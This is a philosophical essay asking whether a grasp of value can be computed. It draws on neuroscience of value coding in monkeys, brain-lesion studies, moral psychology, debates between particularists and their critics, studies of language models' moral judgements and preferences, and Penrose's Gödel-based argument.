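The best-known evidence for a utility function in the brain comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices while recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. A monkey that preferred juice A when the amounts were equal would take juice B if there was enough of it. When it was indifferent between one unit of A and about four of B, a unit of A was worth about four times as much to it as a unit of B.

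Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group signalled only which juice it chose. Their responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. A follow-up, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007), found that some neurons' responses to a juice did not depend on the alternative. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) connects this with transitivity. A monkey that chose A over B, B over C and C over A would have to value A more when the alternative was B than when it was C. If each juice keeps the same value whatever else is on offer, choices that follow those values can't form a circle.

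Ines's utility for the forest came from the lottery that left her indifferent. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports a similar experiment with two macaques, which found the probability at which each was indifferent between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble on a larger amount. At that probability, neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, responded about equally to the two options, as one would expect if the neurons encode a utility that satisfies the continuity axiom.

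These experiments define value by what an animal chooses. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal neurons tracked that trade-off too. Recording those neurons would not show whether the pictures were really better than the juice.

### Could a brain choose without values?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that a brain could produce such data without assigning a value to anything. A drink that a monkey wants also attracts its attention and makes it move more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigor will seem to track value. If there are only a few drinks on offer, a neuron that works with many others to encode which drink is which may also respond most to the best one by chance.

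Choosing doesn't require a common scale either. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents and consider size only if the rents are similar. Learning can also happen without a common scale. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever turns out better than expected. It may end up always pulling the third lever. Its probabilities of pulling the four levers would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth lever is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

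People sometimes seem to learn this way. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues that Hayden and Niv discuss, participants learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. Later they tended to choose the better option from the losing pair over the worse option from the winning pair, even though an option that sometimes wins is worth more than one that sometimes loses. That makes sense if they had learned which option to pick in each pair rather than what each was worth.

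Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, their response to a new combination of two cues, each signaling 0.1 ml of juice, should match their response to a single cue signaling 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

Sripada (2026) replies in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that the animal with the levers still uses a common scale while it learns, because it needs total rewards to know which tendencies to strengthen. If the rewards include both food and safety, something has to put them on the same scale. This is a good reply about learning, but the animal may still choose without consulting any values.

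Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, recorded 322 neurons in two monkeys as they chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. A separate coloured bar showed each feature. At any time during the choice, 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons tracked just one feature of one drink, while only about 10 per cent tracked both features of the chosen drink. When a monkey looked at the bar for one drink's sweetness, the neural response also depended on how sweet the other drink was, which suggests that the brain was comparing the drinks on sweetness. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, takes this as evidence against the standard view that the brain values each option before comparing them. He admits that nobody has identified the step that turns the separate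 comparisons into a choice.

A weighted sum of sweetness and probability still described the monkeys' choices well. So a utility function can fit an animal's choices even if few of the recorded neurons seem to encode it, much as Meacham and Weisberg would expect.

Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex has not settled the dispute. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), a weak electric current there disrupted monkeys' comparisons between juices without changing the value of each offer. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that switching off part of the region in rats left such choices intact. Rats may be a poor guide to primates here because the regions may not correspond closely, as Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note. An August 2026 review, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making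 Under Uncertainty*, lists as unresolved whether choice always requires a single combined value.

A program can compare drinks one feature at a time, so Hayden and Niv's view wouldn't support the case for a faculty beyond computation even if it were right. Value perception could still exist if they are wrong, and it could produce its judgments as numbers.

### Unstable choices

Brain damage can show which parts of the brain a person needs to choose consistently. In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, were unusually inconsistent in simple choices. They were more likely than other people to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Camille and colleagues found the same inconsistency in 2011, when patients chose between combinations of foods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded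 that such damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare any value.

But someone who keeps changing her mind can also choose in a circle. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tried to separate the two explanations. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Each chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. One part of the experiment used five items of each kind, and participants saw every pair 15 times.

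Suppose a woman always chooses by a transitive ranking, but her ranking varies from moment to moment. If A is above B in 80 per cent of her rankings and B is above C in 80 per cent, both must be true in at least 60 per cent. In all of those, A is above C, so she should choose A over C at least 60 per cent of the time. In general, if *P*(A, B) is the probability that she chooses A over B, then

*P*(A, B) + *P*(B, C) − *P*(A, C) ≤ 1.

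Only about 5 per cent of all possible patterns of choice among five items satisfy this condition for every three of them. None of the patients' 39 sets of choices significantly violated it, while five of the 60 sets from healthy people did. On other pairs, shown only once, the patients made cyclical choices 9.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for healthy people. Yu and colleagues conclude that the patients' preferences are transitive but unstable.

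The test is more lenient than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass. But the patients weren't choosing at random, and at least three picked some items over others all 15 times. The experiment gives good reason to think that people can have transitive preferences without an intact ventromedial frontal lobe, though they seem to need one to keep their preferences steady. A preference can be steady and still be bad, like Conrad's preference for the car park.

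### Reasoning without feeling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with similar damage. Some could reason normally about social and moral problems in an interview, yet made disastrous decisions in their own lives. They also lacked the slight increase in sweating that most people show when they look at disturbing pictures. Damasio suggested that bodily responses like this one normally steer people away from bad options before they have thought them through.

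In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game. Two of its four decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make a profit. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that the patients kept choosing badly even after repeated losses. They did so again in a version where the penalties came first and the rewards later. This suggests that they were insensitive to what would happen later, rather than greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties.

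The patients may have chosen badly because the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a good first impression. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards in a 2005 study so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. This explanation is simpler than the one a follower of Scheler might give, that the patients knew the facts but could not feel the difference in value. The game is also a poor test of whether feeling reveals value, because the better deck is the one that pays more overall, and a program without feelings could find it by keeping a running total for each deck.

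The same kind of damage can even improve a person's decisions. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) tested 17 people with damage to one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on it. Irrelevant things, such as the size of the last bet, influenced how much the patients staked less than they influenced healthy people.

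In a 2007 study by Michael Koenigs, Damasio and others, six patients with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several. Manohar and colleagues could call their patients more rational because there was a right answer about how much to bet. In the Koenigs study, a utilitarian can say that the damage removed a bias, while someone who thinks such killings are wrong can say that it left the patients unable to feel something important. The experiment is good evidence that emotion influences these judgements, but it doesn't show whether emotion makes them better.

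### Do moral words stand out?

Väyrynen and the defenders of moral perception disagree about whether Norma sees that burning the cat is bad or thinks it a moment later. In 2014, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel ran a related test, flashing words so briefly that participants often could not tell what they had seen. Participants identified moral words more often than non-moral ones. *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification* gives "kill", "moral" and "should" as examples of the moral words, and "die", "useful" and "could" as examples of the others. Gantman and Van Bavel took the result as evidence that moral content reaches awareness more easily.

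Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl obtained similar effects in 2015 with words about clothing and transport, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a special faculty for morality. They attributed the results to memory. Reading "illegal" makes "justice" easier to recognise because the two words are associated. The moral words in the original experiment were related to one another, whereas the comparison words had little in common. Moral words might still have some further advantage, but the original result is no longer good evidence for one.

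Brain recordings give the idea a little more support. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* (2017) found a stronger early response to moral words than to neutral ones, but only in people especially sensitive to harm. These people did not differ from the others in their response to disgusting words, so unpleasantness alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In *Automatic detection of moral information* (2026), immoral items that interrupted a series produced an early response whether or not they were relevant to the participants' task, while moral items produced only a later one.

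So people may well register moral content quickly and without trying, but a physicist with years of practice also registers a proton's trail quickly. The 2017 finding that the response depends on what a person cares about fits Väyrynen's account at least as well as Audi's. None of these experiments tests whether people recognise what is good, since someone could pick out the word "kill" quickly and still have appalling views about when killing is acceptable.

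### An unconscious moral grammar

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, proposes a moral faculty that resembles the faculty for language rather than sight. He builds on Noam Chomsky's theory that children acquire language so quickly because they are born with a universal grammar. English speakers can hear at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people also have a universal moral grammar, which they use without being aware of it. According to *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025), this grammar would give children what they need to analyse actions and learn the morality of their culture.

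Much of his evidence comes from pairs of cases. Most people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the paired case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* reports that about 10 to 15 per cent of people accept this. One person dies and five live in both cases, and many people who judge them differently can't say why.

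On Mikhail's theory, the mind first works out who does what, what each act causes and which effects are harmful. It then separates the effects a person intends, as an end or as a means, from side effects. Finally, it applies rules that resemble legal ones. One rule forbids attacking people, and another permits an otherwise acceptable act with a harmful side effect if the good it does is great enough and there is no better way to achieve it. Pushing the man is an attack used as the means of stopping the trolley, so the first rule forbids it. The death on the side track is a side effect, so the second rule permits turning the trolley.

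*Early ethics* (2026) mentions 200,000 participants in studies of Mikhail's principles. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same general pattern everywhere, though its strength varied considerably between countries. Mikhail's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the rules are innate, because children everywhere learn early that hitting people is worse than letting them come to harm. The study of young children found, as its title indicates, that they answer like their mothers, which could be due to genes or upbringing. *Moral dilemmas in females* found that girls were more utilitarian than women, so some of the adult pattern may develop later.

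Quick moral judgements can also be consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), participants chose the solution that felt most right in each of 21 scenarios. Each participant could have contradicted herself up to 152 times, but the study found that people's judgements were coherent on the whole. Participants also balanced conflicting values instead of always favouring one.

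If Mikhail is right, people have a distinct moral faculty that works by computation. It would apply rules unconsciously, which would explain why its verdicts come at once and without conscious reasoning, as intuitionists say they do. A program that applied the same rules to the same description of a case would reach the same verdict.

The comparison with language also shows that Mikhail's theory leaves open whether people are right about the footbridge. English speakers can't all be wrong about English grammar, because how they speak determines it, but people who believe in general value think everyone could be wrong about the footbridge. A utilitarian could accept Mikhail's whole account of why people refuse to push the man and still think it would be better if they pushed him.

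## Can a grasp of value be written as rules or learned by a machine?

Mikhail thinks people's moral verdicts come from rules they follow but cannot state. John McDowell had already denied that any set of rules could account for these verdicts, using the example of a kind person in *Virtue and Reason* (1979).

### Kindness without a rulebook

A kind person reliably acts kindly when a situation calls for it. She notices that it calls for kindness and acts for that reason, not from blind habit, so McDowell describes her sensitivity as a kind of knowledge and compares it to perception. This sensitivity has to take in more than people's feelings. A plan may upset one person when what matters is that someone else has a right to it, and a kind person must be able to tell when this is so. McDowell concludes that kindness and fairness belong to a single sensitivity.

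If a person's grasp of value could be written as rules, we could deduce each of her judgements from a general principle and a plain fact about the situation. McDowell finds it quite implausible that any adult's moral outlook would fit into such principles. However carefully the rules were written, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

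Suppose someone misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends, together with the fact that this one needs comfort, explains why she would do this. But she has other concerns too, and something must explain why this one prevailed. A ranking of her concerns would explain that, but McDowell thinks nobody could write one in advance for every situation. In his view, she instead sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. He also denies that she always weighs one reason against another. When a brave person sees that she must stay in a dangerous place, he thinks the danger is silenced, meaning that it gives her no reason at all to run away. A utility function with a fixed weight for safety can't represent this, though one whose weights vary with the situation could.

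This case for uncodifiability depends on trusting a person's judgment about a particular case over the rule it conflicts with. A utilitarian has a very short code, and thinks that a person who finds its result wrong may be mistaken. A defender of rules can also add an exception whenever a counterexample turns up. McDowell expects the exceptions will never run out, but he doesn't prove it.

McDowell spends more effort on an objection about consistency, which is that judgements that follow no principle may seem to be a string of separate decisions. He answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he did earlier, including saying "I'm adding 2", fits this continuation as well as it fits ours. Yet we are confident that other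 people won't go on like this. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, and that we only imagine a formula guiding us. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, judgements of kindness can depend on it without being illusory.

McDowell is defending judgement without a formula, not arguing against algorithms. He allows that a scientist might have good physiological grounds for predicting that someone will write 1002 after 1000. But he objects to inferring a mental mechanism from a few answers and then assuming that it guarantees all the rest.

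### Do kind acts have anything in common?

Taking soup to a neighbour can be kind, and so can leaving her alone or telling her that her business is going to fail. Philosophers call kindness "shapeless" if kind acts share nothing we could describe without evaluative words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, quotes McDowell's claim that, however many kind acts we listed, there might be no non-evaluative way to group just those acts together. Tsu's example is an elderly man in China who shows filial piety by dancing in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A foreign visitor could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not see why they are pious.

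The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. A promise to do something is usually a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the thing promised is immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need and which might even lead her into error. Critics often assume that particularists must believe in shapelessness, the view that right acts have no non-moral feature in common, because any such feature would give us a principle. According to Tsu, Dancy objects to this account of his view and makes a broader claim, that even if moral properties turned out to be natural ones, no pattern would connect them with an act's other natural properties.

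Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They point out how much moral judgement depends on plain description. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we change them back. As Tsu presents it, their argument is roughly this:

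1. People learn a word like "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that they have picked up a pattern that the examples and the new cases share.
4. So right acts share a pattern at the level of plain description, even if nobody can state it.

The pattern may be untidy. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share a third. No feature belongs to all four, but every game has at least one of the three, and someone could learn to recognise games by them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people could apply the word "right" consistently if right acts lacked even this sort of pattern.

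Tsu collects several answers. Jay Garfield argued that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case someone should have stated it by now. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. People also use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

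The last two answers suggest that there is no single common feature, but they give little reason to doubt that there is a pattern. A program can measure how similar something is to a typical bird, and it can test for jade by checking for jadeite or nephrite.

McDowell's own position is harder to refute. He holds that right acts may have nothing in common except how people with a certain upbringing respond to them. Tsu notes that McDowell has to claim only that the acts need not share a pattern, whereas his opponents claim that they must. Still, people respond to what they see and hear, so whatever leads them from the soup or the dance to a verdict is a kind of pattern. It might make no sense to a creature with different responses, and perhaps nobody could write it down in a manual. McDowell can accept all this, but it gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't learn the pattern.

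Shapelessness may not be special to value. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that more general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain it. People make chairs from steel, wicker and ice, and it is hard to say what the chairs have in common without mentioning sitting, but few people would say that recognising a chair takes a special faculty.

### A network that learns from cases

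Garfield's objection assumes that people can learn only patterns simple enough to state. The philosopher Paul Churchland rejects that assumption in *Rules* (2015). He describes his Aunt Betty, who could no longer understand or form sentences after a stroke. She could not have followed the rule "share things out fairly", but she still comforted crying children and divided the pastries fairly. Memorising 10,000 rules would not make anyone a good basketball player either, because no player could find the right rule and apply it in time.

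Older chess programs follow explicit rules, and Churchland uses them to show how badly this method would suit a brain. With about 30 legal moves a turn, looking ahead two moves for each side means examining 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences, and looking ahead four moves for each side means examining about 656 billion. IBM's Deep Blue could search on this scale when it beat the world champion in 1997, but nerve cells are far too slow to do so.

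On Churchland's account, the brain relies on trained networks instead. *Rules* describes a small one that recognises emotions in faces, in the section *An alternative account of moral skill*. Its first layer has 4,096 cells, which together represent an image. Each connects to all 80 cells in a second layer, making 327,680 connections, and each connection multiplies the signal by its own strength. If a second-layer cell received signals of 0.9 and 0.4 through connections with strengths of 2 and 0.5, it would add 1.8 and 0.2 to get 2. The second layer passes its results in the same way to five final cells, one for each emotion.

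Before training, the network's answers are useless. A training program compares each answer with the correct one and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. After enough faces, the network gets new faces right as well, although it contains no rule that a raised mouth means happiness. Churchland thinks people learn to recognise cheating or cruelty in much the same way, as years of experience adjust the connections between their brain cells.

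Churchland and McDowell agree about much, including how moral argument works. In Churchland's example, one side in a dispute about abortion calls the embryo a clutch of cells and the other calls it a miniature person. Each side tries to make the case look more like one that both already understand. McDowell also thinks that a skilful description can change how someone sees a case without proving anything.

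But every step in Churchland's network is a computation. Like a phone's face recognition program, the network has a skill that is computable, even though it is uncodifiable in the sense philosophers usually mean. Churchland contrasts brains with digital computers because brains do these calculations in parallel. Researchers still run such networks on digital computers, so the contrast concerns speed and method, not which answers a machine can reach.

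Aunt Betty's case is weaker evidence against rules than the basketball player's, because she had spent decades talking about fairness before her stroke. The philosopher Andy Clark (2000), in *Word and Action*, argued that moral thought depends on how rules and wordless know-how interact, so neither can explain it alone. Churchland (2009), in *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition*, accepted this.

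The bigger difficulty is that someone has to supply the correct answers. Churchland says that children in bad surroundings may learn very well and still acquire twisted moral categories. He thinks societies can improve their categories by living with the consequences, as scientists improve theories by experiment. Experience can show that a custom leads to feuds, but people still have to judge that feuds are bad. A network that learned this judgment from its teachers can't use it to check whether they were right.

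### An algorithm for being moved

Carlsmith's examples of attunement look harder to explain by training, since nobody taught Zadie Smith to love Joni Mitchell. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sketched an explanation in reply to Carlsmith's essay. He starts with a standard agent design in which one part proposes plans and predicts their results, a "utility function box" scores the predictions, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring plan. Byrnes thinks the human brain is close to this design, with two changes.

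One change is that the box starts out blank or random, and a separate system of innate drives keeps editing it. Something similar happens in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It received a reward only for winning, but from this it learned to score board positions, and so to favour patterns its programmers never mentioned. The other change is that the box can score anything in a person's picture of the world, not only future outcomes, so people can find a rule or a virtue appealing in itself.

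On this account, people are bound to have experiences that change their values, and they can come to value having such experiences. The experience at Tintern Abbey changed how Smith's brain scored the songs.

Byrnes offered this as a sketch, and it gives no way to tell which changes are for the better. He points out that people also fear having their values changed, for example by heroin or brainwashing. Someone who thinks we perceive value could accept the whole mechanism and add that it brought Smith's scores closer to what the songs were worth.

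### Machines that go on to new cases

Language models are a practical test of the pattern reply. A language model is a very large neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Nobody gives it a definition of kindness. If people's use of moral words followed no learnable pattern, the network should do badly on new cases.

Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released an early example, Delphi, in 2021 and described it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* in 2025. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly about everyday situations, and human raters agreed with more than 90 per cent of its verdicts on new situations. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

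Soon after its release, users found that Delphi would approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, it had agreed with people over a long run of cases and then gave an answer that nobody who understood the point would give. The 2025 paper also reports that Delphi had social biases and limited awareness of other cultures. The experiment supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that there is a pattern to learn, but Delphi learned a slightly different pattern from the one people use.

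In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings may partly reflect how fluently the model writes. They are evidence that its advice was better only if the participants were good judges of advice, and a mistake that most Americans share would not show up in the ratings.

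Even this check may be disappearing. Smart and colleagues describe alignment researchers replacing human raters with language models that rate other models' answers. Two models trained on much the same text could easily agree on a wrong answer.

A follower of McDowell can accept all these results. The models learned from sentences in which people call acts kind, cruel or fair, so they could imitate the verdicts of people with the right sensitivity. But they extended those verdicts to new cases without anyone writing down the rules, and someone who thinks no machine could do this has to explain how the models did it.

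### Coherent choices, up to a point

A machine could match human verdicts in individual cases without its answers being consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presented each pair in both orders and counted the answers.

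They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and larger numbers into probabilities closer to 1. If the hospital had an average utility of 1 and the forest 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the number in the outer brackets would be 1, and the model should pick the hospital about 84 per cent of the time.

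Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The preferences of the largest formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

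Coherent preferences don't guarantee a grasp of value, since Conrad's preference for the car park was coherent too. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and few people would say that this shows a grasp of what lives are worth.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries, but on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it again favoured some countries over others. The neutral answers are coherent, since a ranking in which everything ties is complete and transitive. But they give a different ranking from the forced choices, and it isn't clear which ranking, if either, is the model's own.

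Khan and colleagues also gave survey questions to five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical variation between countries. People are sensitive to wording too, as the runaway trolley experiment showed, so instability alone doesn't prove that a model has no preferences. But it means that a utility function fitted to one kind of question may not predict the answers to another.

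*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models on religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. But the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, because the outcomes the models ranked highly did not work as incentives.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. An exchange rate like ten lives for one may therefore be specific to one use of a model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) examined how six models judge which flights, apartments or hotels someone else would prefer, given a description of that person's tastes. The models' answers about single items persistently disagreed with their answers about pairs of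 offers, whereas answers based on one stable utility function would agree.

A utility function can fit a model's choices without producing them, as with the monkeys choosing drinks. But Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's utility from activity inside the network, and in larger models these predictions matched the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some evidence that the networks represent something like utility, at least while they are answering questions of this kind.

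### Knowing why something is good

There is good evidence that language models can match most human verdicts on everyday cases, and that their choices are fairly coherent as long as the questions keep the same form. There is much less evidence that they understand why anything is good.

Someone who understands why the hospital is good should change her verdict if the reason disappears, say because a mobile clinic already treats everyone in the valley. She should keep it if only the wording of the question changes. Delphi's answers about the bear do change with the reasons, though this is a small test. The models that Khan and colleagues studied often changed their answers when only the wording changed, though those models date from 2024 and early 2025.

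Asking a model for its reasons is a weaker test, because a speaker can offer a reason that had nothing to do with the verdict. J.W., the patient with disconnected hemispheres, probably did so when he attributed one of his choices to blonde hair. GPT-4o's justifications impressed Dillion's participants, but they too may have had nothing to do with its verdicts. A more informative test would be to remove the feature that a model cites and see whether its verdict changes.

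A model that passed thousands of such tests would be responding to the features that make things good, however its network stored them. But McDowell's kind person is also moved to comfort a friend just by seeing that the friend needs it. The rankings in the June 2026 study of incentives do not seem to move the models in that way. Even if they did, a defender of value perception could ask whether the model was aware of the friend's need as a reason to act or had only learned what people do when they are aware of such a reason.

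## Could the good be beyond computation in the mathematical sense?

Some algorithm can always handle a finite number of cases, so anyone who thinks the good is beyond computation has to make a claim about infinitely many cases. Even a machine that passed thousands of tests would have dealt with only finitely many.

### What no program can work out

In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape by following a finite table of instructions. A question with many instances, such as whether a given number is prime, is computable if one such machine eventually stops with the right answer for every instance. Mathematicians generally accept that a Turing machine could compute anything a person could compute by following fixed steps.

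Any ranking of finitely many options is computable, whatever makes it correct. If we allow ties, there are only 13 ways to rank the hospital, the forest and the car park. We could write 13 short programs, each storing a different ranking, and one of them would be right. The ranking is computable even though we might not know which program is right, which is a problem about how people know what is good.

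Some questions with infinitely many instances are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, even though each case has a definite answer. So facts about value could be definite and still not be computable.

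### Goodness as something brains compute

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that brains compute goodness. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he argues that words like "fair" and "right" name logical functions, which take a description of a situation and return a verdict. Suppose three people find a pie at the same moment, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. If nothing else about the case matters, fairness means dividing the pie equally, so each person gets a third, whatever Zaire thinks. Nobody could find this fairness by grinding up the pie, but two times three is 6 even though nobody could find a 6 by grinding up a table that holds a heap of two apples and a heap of three. Yudkowsky adds that no change to the physical world, such as rewriting a stone tablet of morality, could make it good to kill babies. He concludes that goodness belongs to logic rather than physics.

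He also explains why Moore's question feels open. People's moral feelings are about things like life, happiness and friendship, and people can't read the code that produces those feelings. If someone wrote out the whole function, Ines could see that it ranked the hospital first and still wonder whether the hospital was really better, because the written function would not resemble her own way of thinking. A written description of what her brain does when she sees blue would not look blue either. This plausibly explains why a correct definition would leave the question open, but an incorrect definition would leave it open too, so the explanation is no evidence that goodness is a function of this kind.

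The main objection is that Yudkowsky settles what is good by choosing whose function to use. He imagines Clippy, a machine that cares only about making paperclips. He says "better" already names the function our brains compute, which ranks life above paperclips, while Clippy computes something else. If someone asks for a further standard, Yudkowsky replies that it would be one more ordering, and would probably rank life above paperclips too. But it would still be our standard, not Clippy's. David Lewis had much the same problem with people who value cruelty. Yudkowsky does a little better because he ties goodness to the function itself, so a drug that made everyone love cruelty would not make cruelty good. But a believer in general value wants to say that Clippy is missing something, and on Yudkowsky's account it is only computing a different function.

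A reader of the essay worried that human intuitions might differ too much for "we" to pick out a single function. Yudkowsky allows that in some disputes about fairness, people may be using the same word for different functions. Even if goodness is a logical function, it may not be one that anyone can compute. Whether a program halts is also a matter of logic, yet no algorithm can decide this for every program. Yudkowsky assumes that brains only compute.

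### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies this. His argument, which develops one that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961, starts from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Penrose's version is about programs, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on:

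1. Suppose a program *A* tries to show that other programs run for ever. Given the number of a program and an input, *A* stops only if that program never stops on that input. In this sense *A* is sound.
2. If we give *A* the pair (*n*, *n*), it has only one number to work on. So *A*, used in this way, is itself one of the numbered programs, say program *k*.
3. Program *k* running on input *k* is therefore the same computation as *A* running on the pair (*k*, *k*).
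4. If that computation stopped, then program *k* would never stop on input *k*, because *A* is sound. That is a contradiction, so the computation never stops.
5. We now know that program *k* runs for ever on input *k*, but *A* will never tell us so.

These steps are a valid proof. They also establish Turing's result, because anyone with a program that solved the halting problem could turn it into a sound *A* that missed nothing, and step 5 rules that out.

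Lucas concluded that no mathematician is a machine. If *A* contained all of a mathematician's methods, she could follow the steps above and learn something *A* can't establish. But she can do this only if she knows *A* is sound. Penrose (1990), in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, admits that she may have no way of knowing which program she is, let alone whether it is sound.

Penrose tries to close the gap by pointing out that mathematicians can convince one another. Once they fully grasp a correct proof, they agree, so they must all be using in effect the same program. If they could recognise that program as theirs, they could go beyond it, so it must be too obscure for any of them to know that it is valid. Penrose thinks this is absurd, because mathematicians don't accept rules they can't understand. They break every proof down into simple, obvious steps.

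The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, finds nothing absurd in the idea that a program could capture all of someone's reasoning without her being able to tell that it never makes a mistake. Such a program might be as complicated as a brain. It might be more like a large network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no than a set of axioms and rules that she could check one at a time. Even if she found every step of an ordinary proof obvious, she could still be unable to tell from a listing of the network that its answers were always right.

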